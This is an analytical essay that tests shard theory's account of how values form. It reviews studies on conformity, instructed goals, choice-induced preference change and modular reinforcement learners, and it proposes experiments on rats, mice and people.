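This is some of the best evidence for shard theory's account of how values begin. If a child's kindness has often led to treats, the child might come to want other people's smiles even when no treat follows. But cues don't always keep their value this way. The salt lever in Robinson and Berridge's experiment became attractive as soon as the rats needed salt, so its appeal depended on what it predicted.

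Decisions about harm also seem to depend on separate predictions. Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict*, had people learn to choose between symbols that affected their own winnings and the shocks another person received. Their choices fit a model that predicted money and shocks separately better than one that stored a single combined value from past outcomes. In simplified form,

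value = *w* × expected money − (1 − *w*) × expected shock

where *w* is how much the person cares about money relative to the other person's pain. Suppose one symbol scores 0.8 for both money and shock, the other scores 0.2 for both, and *w* is 0.7. The harmful symbol is worth 0.56 − 0.24 = 0.32 and the gentler one 0.14 − 0.06 = 0.08, so this person chooses harm. If the money stops, the values become −0.24 and −0.06, and the person can switch immediately, which a model-free learner could not do. The model resembles the reward bases proposal for salt, and like that proposal it doesn't explain where the weights come from.

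### Taking on other people's preferences

People also learn from others without being rewarded themselves. Rigoli describes two ways this could create new ends. A girl who sees her brother win praise for playing the piano may come to value playing because she has watched it lead to something good. Or she may adopt his interest whether or not it brings him any reward. Rigoli calls the second process imitative incentive learning and suggests that it evolved because it helps people cooperate and learn from one another. Shard theory can explain the first process fairly easily if observed rewards act like experienced ones, but the second doesn't require a reward.

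The best-known evidence that reinforcement is behind conformity comes from Vasily Klucharev and colleagues (2009). Women in a scanner rated the attractiveness of faces and then saw what they believed was the average rating from a group of other women. When they rated the faces again later, their ratings moved towards the group's. Disagreement with the group raised activity in the middle of the frontal cortex and lowered it in the lower striatum, much as a negative prediction error does, and the size of these changes predicted who would conform. In 2011 Klucharev's group disrupted the frontal area with magnetic pulses, and people conformed less.

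On this account, disagreeing with others is like missing an expected reward. Marie Levorsen and colleagues (2021) tested the comparison by giving 25 people both a conformity task and a reward-learning task. Disagreement and prediction errors activated overlapping areas, but the finer patterns of activity within those areas were largely different. This weakens the claim that the two are the same signal, though scans may be too coarse to detect a shared mechanism.

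Conformity in rating faces may also be short-lived. Yi Huang and colleagues reported in 2014 that it lasted no more than three days. Participants might have treated the group's ratings as information about how attractive a face was, then forgotten that information.

Empathy is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a value. *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* found that people reported more empathy for others' pain after watching people who showed a lot of it, and less after watching people who showed very little. Their responses in the anterior insula, an area closely associated with empathy, also changed. In the learning model, each prediction error was the difference between the reaction a person expected to see and the one they saw, with no reward involved. Despite the paper's title, this is closer to shard theory's account of how people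 build a world model than to its account of how they form values. Participants might also have changed their ratings because they had learned how much empathy people usually express.

### What instructions change

Instructions can make people ignore their own experience. Bradley Doll and colleagues (2009) misled some participants about how often choosing one symbol would be rewarded. These participants kept choosing it even when their results showed that other symbols were better.

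The instruction could have overridden accurate learning at the moment of choice, or it could have distorted the learning itself. Doll and colleagues' evidence favoured distortion, with participants learning more from wins that agreed with the instruction and less from losses that contradicted it. If α₊ and α₋ are the learning rates for wins and losses, a symbol with a chance *p* of winning settles at about

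*V* = *p*α₊ / (*p*α₊ + (1 − *p*)α₋)

With equal learning rates for wins and losses, the learned value of a symbol that wins 40% of the time settles at 0.4. If a sentence the person heard at the start makes them learn three times as much from wins as from losses, the same rewards produce a value of about 0.67.

Lauren Atlas and colleagues (2016) studied how instructions affect learning about mild shocks. Participants learned which of two images came before a shock, and the images swapped roles several times. Participants who were told about each swap began sweating more at the newly dangerous image right away. Activity in the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex followed what participants had heard, but activity in the amygdala, which helps the brain learn about threats, depended on their own experience with the shocks. Instructions therefore affect some of the brain's learning systems much more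 than others.

These results are a problem for any attempt to predict a person's values from reward history alone. They don't show that instructions make people value new things for their own sake, because the participants wanted to win and avoid shocks throughout, and the experimenters told them how. Similarly, a parent who says that lying hurts people may be giving a child a new reason to avoid lying, based on the child's existing concern for others.

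### Goals that act as rewards

Experiments on goals come closer to showing that thought can create something new to pursue. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, told participants which of several abstract images counted as a goal. Participants saw each image only once, so it had no time to become a learned reinforcer. They still learned from getting the goal images, which produced reward-like responses in dopamine-related brain areas. The more strongly the prefrontal cortex responded when a participant took in the goal, the more reliable the later reward signal was.

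Goals were a less effective reward than points. Molinaro and Collins, in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, repeated the behavioural part of the experiment online. Participants had to work out which of three keys went with each picture. In a group of 90 people, accuracy was 79% when correct answers earned points and 65% when they produced a goal image that changed on every trial. Another 93 people had the same goal image throughout. Their accuracy was 79% with points and 76% with the goal image, and they came to like that image more than the one that marked a wrong answer. Molinaro and Collins also note that McDougle and colleagues found no significant prediction error for goals in one part of the striatum, so the brain may not process goals and points in exactly the same way.

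Remembering a goal also uses mental resources. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) varied the number of goal images in each block from one to four, and 54 participants learned less well as the number rose. In another experiment, 51 people learned better when one feature identified every goal (for instance, all the goal shapes were solid) than when they had to combine shape, colour and fill, although they had seen the goals equally often.

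Molinaro and Collins suggest that working memory holds a new goal at first, and that a simple rule for recognising success can later move into long-term memory. This could help explain why some resolutions last. It is easier to check at every meal whether you have kept a resolution to eat no meat than to check whether you are living more kindly. But the experiments lasted a single session, and the researchers don't claim to know how the brain does this.

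Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield (2019) offer a general account of goals as rewards. Just as the body has a target for salt or temperature, they propose that the mind has targets of its own, and that getting closer to one is rewarding:

reward = distance from goal before − distance from goal after

If someone wants to be able to run 10 kilometres and improves from 4 to 6, their distance from the goal falls from 6 to 4 and the reward is 2. Someone who doesn't care about running gets no such reward from the same improvement. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, cite evidence that marathon runners' satisfaction depends on the time they had aimed for.

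This account still has to explain where the targets come from. Molinaro and Collins suggest that people choose goals by their expected value, which they may learn from experience, work out by planning or infer from what others pursue. Someone might decide to become a doctor for the salary or because they admire a doctor. They admit that this explanation can become circular, since goals determine what is rewarding and rewards help determine which goals people choose. A shard theorist could avoid this circularity by tracing every goal back to inborn rewards, but the experimental results don't require that explanation.

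People may also pursue an instructed goal only as a means to something else. Rigoli gives the example of volunteers who follow a psychologist's instructions in order to feel capable, avoid boredom or please the experimenter. The students in Molinaro and Collins' online experiments earned course credit, and probably few of them cared about abstract images for their own sake. Nobody seems to have tested whether people will still seek a goal image once it no longer signals success.

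### Choosing and reflecting

A decision can change a preference without any new reward. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household goods and then choose one of two to take home. When they rated the goods again, they usually rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. For decades, psychologists took this as evidence that people come to like what they choose.

In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the method produces this pattern even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman's real liking for a toaster is 6 and for a lamp is 4, but she rates them slightly carelessly at first and gives both a 5. She then picks the toaster because she prefers it. If her second ratings are more accurate, a gap of 2 appears between them, but it reflects a preference she had before she chose.

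Researchers can correct for this by asking another group to rate everything twice before choosing. Any gap in that group can't result from the choice, so

effect of choosing = gap when the choice comes between the ratings − gap when it comes after them

Maya Enisman and colleagues (2021) combined 43 studies, with about 2,200 participants, that had avoided the artefact. Choosing still changed preferences, by about 0.4 standard deviations. So the effect is real, but the artefact could account for much of what the early studies measured.

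Tali Sharot and colleagues (2012) found that hypothetical choices between holiday destinations still affected how people rated those destinations two and a half to three years later. The participants were not given a holiday, so if reinforcement caused the change, the reward must have come from the choice itself. Another possibility is that they remembered choosing a place and inferred that they liked it.

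Giving reasons can have a similar effect even when the original choice was not the person's own. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) asked people for their views on political issues and secretly altered some of the answers. Many participants accepted the altered answers as their own, and their attitudes shifted in that direction for up to a week. The shift was larger among participants who had explained the false answer. This shows that reflection can change attitudes, but not that it makes them more consistent with what a person already cares about.

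Moral argument can also affect everyday behaviour. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradley Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) randomly assigned 1,143 university students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving, then examined the students' purchases on campus. Among students who discussed meat, the share of purchases containing it fell from 52% to 45%, while the other group's share stayed at 52%. Andrew Jalil and colleagues later found that a single talk about meat's effects on health and the climate reduced students' meat purchases for at least three years.

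No sensory reward directly followed these arguments. Shard theorists could say that the arguments activated existing concern for animals or health, which seems plausible for many of the students. The classes would then have given them a new way to act on values they already had. But if a student who repeatedly avoids meat comes to care about avoiding it for its own sake, reflection has helped to start a value that we would not have predicted from the student's earlier rewards.

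### How stable personal values are

A three-year effect on lunch is unusually long for this research. Psychologists study more general values with questionnaires that ask people how important aims such as security, achievement or caring for others are to them. These questionnaires are often based on a system by Shalom Schwartz. Taciano Milfont and colleagues (2016) followed nearly 4,000 adults in New Zealand for three years and found that their values were largely stable. People who cared more than others about security at the start generally still did at the end.

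Stability of this kind doesn't favour any one account of how values form. Someone who keeps the same job and friends gets similar rewards every year, but also hears similar opinions and has the same genes. The questionnaires also measure values in general, without describing a situation that could trigger a particular shard. Someone could give the same answer about honesty every year while lying regularly to their boss and never to their children.

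Studies of people whose surroundings change are more informative. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues surveyed people of Finnish descent before and after they moved from Russia to Finland. After the move, the migrants put more weight on security and on concern for all people, and less on power and achievement. About two years later, some of these changes had partly reversed. Shard theory would predict that living in a new country changes people's values, but it doesn't clearly predict the reversal, since the migrants were still living in Finland. The stress of moving may have temporarily changed what seemed important to them.

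A short exercise can also change how important people say a value is. Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv (2014) had participants read about the importance of helping others and then argue for it. Participants rated helping as more important for at least four weeks afterwards and were more willing to volunteer. This is stronger evidence of a change in values than a change in how someone rates a face, but a month is short compared with the decades a person may hold a value.

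Laboratory preferences are most useful for showing that a process exists. They are not good evidence about lifelong values when the preference requires no sacrifice, disappears within days or depends on the experimenter's approval. Most results on conformity and instructed goals have at least one of these weaknesses or have not been checked for them.

### Reinforcement or a separate source

Shard theorists could explain most of these findings by treating approval, agreement and success as rewards. A friend's opinion or a private decision would then shape values by the same process as a juice reward in an experiment. Alternatively, people may come to value something for its own sake through imitation, argument or choice, with reinforcement only helping to maintain that value.

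McDougle and colleagues' results suggest that learning from goals and learning from ordinary rewards share some machinery, because an image with no reward history produced a reward-like signal and people learned from it. This complicates shard theory's account. In the theory's juice example, an inborn circuit supplies the reward and the value follows, whereas in the experiment the participant's understanding of the goal came first and made the image rewarding. If thoughts can supply reward, the theory needs to explain which thoughts do so. Otherwise, it can fit any value after the fact.

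To support the reinforcement reading, researchers would need to show that a reward signal comes before a lasting change in what someone values and that the change does not occur without the signal. Levorsen and colleagues' results suggest that overlapping activity on a brain scan is not enough. Supporting the alternative reading would require evidence of a value that forms without approval or any other identifiable reward and lasts after the person's original reason for it has gone.

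Neither kind of evidence exists yet for values such as honesty or fairness. The findings so far best fit a mixed account, in which other people and instructions mostly change what a person expects, while goals can temporarily change what counts as a reward. A student who stops eating meat after a philosophy class would buy the same food whether she kept it up because her friends admire her for it, because each meatless meal satisfies a goal, or because she still finds the argument convincing.

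## Experiments that could separate shard theory from its rivals

A reader of the founding post asked whether shard theory makes falsifiable predictions, perhaps about biases or moral decisions. One author replied that the best way to refute the theory is to refute its assumptions. It would fail if the brain didn't do reinforcement learning, and it would explain little about human values if evolution had given the mind many specialised modules. Predicting a particular person's values is harder, because they depend on past rewards and on what the person believed about those rewards at the time. The author accepted that the theory rules out few values or actions, and thought this was appropriate because people value such different things.

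Tests of shard theory's assumptions could refute the theory, but they can't do much to support it, because most of its rivals also assume that the brain does reinforcement learning.

Pope gave Filan a similar answer and used an example from the founding post to show what the theory rules out. If most people felt anxious near very tall sunflowers, a shard theorist would look for inborn reward circuits that could have built this anxiety and find none, so the theory couldn't explain it. People don't feel this anxiety, but everyone already knew that, so Pope called the result a retrodiction. He said most of the theory's successes are of this kind.

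The sunflower example rules out less than it seems to. If people did fear tall sunflowers, someone could suggest that wasps gather on them and that many children have been stung nearby. To reject that explanation, we would need a list of the inborn signals and a record of what happened to the children. The closest real case may be the salt lever, which attracted rats although no reward had ever followed it.

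*Shard Theory: An Overview* sets a higher standard, which is to predict what a learner will come to value from the rewards it gets. It also accepts that some human behaviour the theory can't explain might falsify it. But the rivals it names are weak. One is that a learner comes to value a single random thing that accompanied reward, and the other is that it always values reward itself. Shard theory could predict better than both and still do worse than an account based on planning, repetition or bodily need.

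### Predictions that every theory shares

Another reader thought that most of shard theory's claims were at least roughly true, but that almost none of the true ones were new. In the reader's view, they had already appeared in work on predictive processing, which treats the brain as a system for predicting its input, and in models of the mind as many agents. The reader found the new claims mostly confused, including the one about what genes can't access, and complained that the new vocabulary makes older research hard to find. Someone else noticed that shards resemble the "options" in a 1999 paper by Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh, which are learned routines that a higher-level controller can start and stop, and that reward can improve.

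A theory can be right without being original. But if a rival makes the same prediction, the result can't favour either of them:

odds after the result = odds before × *P*(result | shard theory) / *P*(result | rival)

Much of the dopamine evidence does little to separate shard theory from temporal-difference models, because both predict it about equally well. Suppose a mouse has a 95% chance of repeating an action after a burst of dopamine under either theory. Seeing it repeat the action would not change the odds in favor of shard theory, however often the experiment succeeded. A result with an 80% chance under shard theory and a 20% chance under its rival would multiply those odds by four.

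### A minimal model

To find results of the more useful kind, we need a version of shard theory that gives numbers. A simple one is

*P*(action | context) ∝ exp[β × Σ *w*ᵢ(context) × *Q*ᵢ(action)]

Each *Q*ᵢ is a set of action values learned from one reinforcement history, such as a child's history with juice. The weight *w*ᵢ is how strongly the present context activates that history, and β is how consistently the child chooses the action with the higher total. I­n the rival model, the brain learns one value function that takes the context as an input:

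*P*(action | context) ∝ exp[β × *Q*(context, action)]

Suppose a child has a juice module and a friend module. The juice module gives a value of 1 to fetching juice, 0.6 to asking for it and 0 to finding a friend. The friend module gives a value of 1 to finding a friend and 0 to the other two actions. In the kitchen, the juice module has a weight of 1 and the friend module has a weight of 0.5. At a party, the weights are reversed.

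| Action | Total in the kitchen | Total at a party |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch juice | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ask for juice | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Find a friend | 0.5 | 1 |

If β is 2 and the child can fetch juice or find a friend, the child fetches juice 73% of the time in the kitchen and 27% at a party. A single value function that stores the six totals predicts the same choices. The same is true for any other numbers, because a flexible enough function can store the totals of any set of modules. A modeller can also turn any single function into modules by inventing one for each context.

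The models can make different predictions in a new context. Suppose that on a train the child fetches juice 83% of the time when the alternative is to do nothing, which has a value of 0. That implies a total of 0.8 for fetching juice, and since only the juice module supports fetching, its weight must be 0.8. The total for asking for juice must then be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the child should ask 72% of the time when the alternative is to do nothing. A single function can assign any value to asking on the train, unless its modeller has specified how it generalises.

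Interfering with what the child has learned can also separate shard theory from its rivals. The table below shows how often the child would fetch juice instead of finding a friend after losing part of that learning.

| What the child has lost | In the kitchen | At a party |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 27% |
| The juice module | 27% | 12% |
| Everything a single function stored about the kitchen | 50% | 27% |

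Losing the juice module affects both places, while losing the kitchen values affects only the kitchen.

Russell and Zimdars's *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* shows that even a modular learner's mistakes may reveal nothing about its structure. Each subagent learns from its own reward and reports a value for every action, and an arbitrator picks the action with the highest total. If the subagents use Sarsa, meaning that they learn from the action the whole agent takes next, the agent's behaviour becomes optimal, as a single learner's could.

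If the subagents use Q-learning instead, each one learns as if the agent will next take the action that subagent rates highest, and the agent behaves worse. A juice module might then support leaving the house because it predicts a trip to the shop, although the child nearly always goes to the playground. Such errors would be evidence of separate learners even in familiar contexts, but shard theory doesn't specify which learning rule shards use.

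### Modular learners and human transfer

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, built a learner much like the minimal model. Their simulated agents moved around a grid with four resources in different places. Each agent had four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or hydration, and had to keep them all near a target of 5. Each level fell with every step and rose when the agent found the matching resource.

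One agent used a single neural network and one reward that combined all four needs. The other, a modular agent, had a separate network for each need. Each network learned only from changes in its own need's level, and the agent chose the action with the highest total value across the networks. Both agents had the same number of adjustable parameters.

Both agents learned the task, but the modular agent reached stable levels sooner and needed almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one module has the most influence, the agent goes to places where the other modules can learn. Halfway through, the researchers fixed one level at 20, a value the networks had never encountered. The single-network agent then regulated the other three levels much worse and didn't clearly recover, while the modular agent was hardly affected.

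The reward formula may explain part of this difference. For a module, discomfort is the square of the distance from the target, so reducing a distance from 2 to 1 earns 4 − 1 = 3. For the single network, discomfort is the square root of the sum of the four distances, each raised to the fourth power. With one level stuck 15 above its target, the same improvement in another level earns

√(15⁴ + 2⁴) − √(15⁴ + 1⁴) ≈ 0.03

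Unless Dulberg and colleagues removed the fixed level from the formula, the single network learned from rewards about 90 times smaller than those the modules received.

The later paper *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) reports that modular agents also coped well when their environment changed and when they had more needs. It suggests that this may be why people have long described themselves as having several selves. However, the researchers gave the agents one module for each need, while shard theory has to explain how separate influences form within a single learner. Shard theory also divides these influences by reinforcement history rather than by need, so one need could be behind several shards.

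Experiments on people show that transfer to new tasks can distinguish strategies that look the same during training. *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans* (Tomov, Schulz and Gershman, 2021) compared reusing earlier solutions with learning a value function across tasks. In three exploratory experiments and a large preregistered one, people who learned the task seemed to reuse earlier solutions.

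*Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* (Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 people with a game about selling gems. Four cities held different numbers of three kinds of gem, and the prices changed from trial to trial. During training, two cities were always the best choices. New prices then made the other two cities best, and participants no longer saw the results of their choices. They still chose one of the trained cities on 69% of these trials, compared with 50% by chance. When they did, they picked the more profitable of the two 93% of the time.

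The participants had little reason to switch, because the better of the two trained cities earned 165 points on average and the best city overall earned 180, according to the published prices and gem numbers. They had also chosen the other two cities on only about 13% of training trials, so they may not have known much about what those cities held. The result fits the idea that reward builds tendencies that people carry into new situations. But the model that Hall-McMaster and colleagues favour evaluates each stored solution and uses the best one, whereas in shard theory the shards jointly influence a plan.

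### What shard theorists would have to specify first

The minimal model needs a measure of similarity between contexts, and its predictions for a party in the child's kitchen depend on which measure is used. If similarity depends on the room, the kitchen weights apply and the model predicts that the child will fetch juice 73% of the time. If it depends on who is there, the party weights apply and the prediction is 27%. Anyone who chose the measure after watching the child could explain either result.

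*A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models* (2018) shows that changing the weights can reverse a preference. Like the reward bases model, it uses bodily needs as the weights. In its example, a moderately salty drink scores 0.5 for salt and 0 for hydration, while a very salty one scores 1 and −2. If both needs have a weight of 1, the totals are 0.5 and −1, so the moderately salty drink scores higher. If the weight for salt rises to 5, the totals become 2.5 and 3, and the very salty drink scores higher. Such weights can account for the salt result, but they predict it only if researchers set them in advance, for instance by measuring sodium in the blood.

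*A Biologically Plausible Architecture of the Striatum* suggests a stricter rule for the weights. Its simulated learner infers its current context and uses only the values it learned there. When a goal moved between two corners of a grid every 150 episodes, the learner switched between two sets of values. Under this rule, one weight in the minimal model would be 1 and the rest 0, so behaviour should change abruptly as one context turns into another.

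Researchers could also estimate the weights from behaviour. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain people's choices. A fair test would estimate the weights from some choices and use them to predict others.

Good transfer alone wouldn't show that values are separate. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* reports that modular networks handled new versions of a task better than undivided ones, even after the undivided networks had ten times the usual training. But the modular networks were divided in how they estimated their situation, not in what they valued.

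Shard theorists would also have to decide which reinforcement events belong to the same shard, since a model with a shard for every context can fit anything. In The Transmitter, Namboodiri makes a similar complaint about temporal-difference learning. He says its theorists usually don't specify which situations the brain tells apart, so they have unlimited ways to adjust a model until it fits. Colleagues have told him that temporal-difference learning is a framework for thinking that experiments can't refute. He worries that researchers credit the whole family of models when any one version succeeds, but don't count it against the family when every known version fails.

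Shard theory has the same problem with contexts, and its founding post also offers no equations that experiments could refute. Individual temporal-difference models do have equations, so experiments can at least refute those versions, as the work on the time between rewards did for models with a fixed learning rate. The minimal model would give experimenters something to test. If it failed, shard theorists would have to say what they were changing and what the new version ruled out.

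### Raising animals with a known history

Experimenters can account for a rat's rewards much more completely than a person's, because they could control all of its meals from weaning. In a lemon-scented chamber, a group of rats would earn sugar by pulling a chain or pressing a lever. In a clove-scented chamber, they would earn grain by poking a port. On days when the lemon smell contained a little clove, the chain would still earn sugar, but the lever would be absent. Some rats would have the two smells swapped, and some would start with grain, because renewal experiments suggest that the order of learning matters.

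The experimenters would then test the rats briefly, without food, in a series of mixtures from pure lemon to pure clove. To measure similarity, they would train other rats to tell lemon from clove, with water as the reward. They would then weight the sugar history for each mixture by how often those other rats treated it as lemon.

If one weight applies to the whole sugar history, pulling and pressing should decline together as the smell changes, in the proportions that the other rats' behaviour predicts. A learner that switches between contexts should do both at full strength and then stop abruptly. With a single value function, pressing would probably decline sooner than pulling, because the rats had pressed the lever in a narrower range of smells. The experimenters could calculate the value function's prediction in advance by training a network on the same experiences.

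The minimal model would fail if pressing declined clearly faster than pulling, or if the similarity measure didn't predict either. Shard theorists could respond by giving each action its own shard, but then a shard would no longer be a group of influences with a shared history. Even this experiment would leave some rewards unrecorded, such as warmth and play with other rats.

### Silencing one reinforcement history

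An experiment in mice might approximate removing the juice module. In some genetically modified mice, neurons that are active while a certain drug is in the body start to make a light-sensitive protein. A laser can later silence those cells without silencing their neighbours.

The mice would work for sugar in some sessions and for time with another mouse in others. Most sugar sessions would take place in a striped chamber and most social sessions in a plain one, with the chambers swapped for the rest. In one group of mice, the experimenters would tag cells in the frontal cortex and striatum during sugar sessions in the striped chamber. They would tag cells in a second group during social sessions in the plain chamber, and in a third while the mice explored the striped chamber without reward.

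If learned influences are separate, silencing the sugar cells should make mice work less for sugar, but not for company, in both chambers. Silencing the social cells should make them work less for company, but not for sugar. If the brain instead stores one set of values for each context, silencing cells from the striped chamber should disrupt work for both rewards there and have little effect in the plain chamber.

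The laser might also make mice forget what sugar is or which action produces it. Almost any theory would predict that such mice stop working for sugar, so this result would not support shard theory. The experimenters would therefore need to check that the mice still expected sugar after a familiar signal and still knew which action earned it.

The modular version would fail if the mice passed the check but silencing always affected both kinds of work equally, or if the effects depended on the chamber rather than the reward. Finding no effect would be less informative, because the important cells might be elsewhere. One reader of the founding post asked how many neurons make up a shard and whether neurons ever move from one shard to another. Repeating the tagging weeks later would begin to answer that.

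### Changing the thought that precedes reward

In people, the most distinctive claim to test is that reward strengthens the thoughts that come before it. Volunteers would press a button and win a dollar on a random half of trials, since a fully expected reward might teach them little. On each trial, they would also plan how to help two unfamiliar charities, spending equal time on each. Half of the volunteers would think about their plan for charity A during the last second before the result, and their plan for charity B about ten seconds earlier. The other half would do the reverse. Everyone would make the same movement and have the same chance of winning.

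A week later, the volunteers would divide real money between the charities. Shard theory predicts they would give more to the charity they had been planning to help when the money arrived. If reward strengthens only movements, or if repetition strengthens whatever people do, the order should make no difference. A planner who knows that the thoughts had no effect on the winnings should also treat the charities alike. The experiments in which mice and people learned to produce a chosen pattern of brain activity didn't test this, because the rewards depended on the pattern.

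People might also come to like a charity only because they associate it with winning. To check this, another group would see a charity's logo just before the money arrived, while planning something unrelated. If shard theory is right, the plan should have a larger effect than the logo.

If the effect is a fifth of a standard deviation, the experiment would need about 196 people (7.84 / 0.2²) to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A precise result close to zero would count against the claim, provided the same volunteers readily learned which of two other buttons paid more. Shard theorists could object that a few dollars in one session can't build a value. That objection is reasonable if they raise it before the experiment and say how many sessions would be enough.
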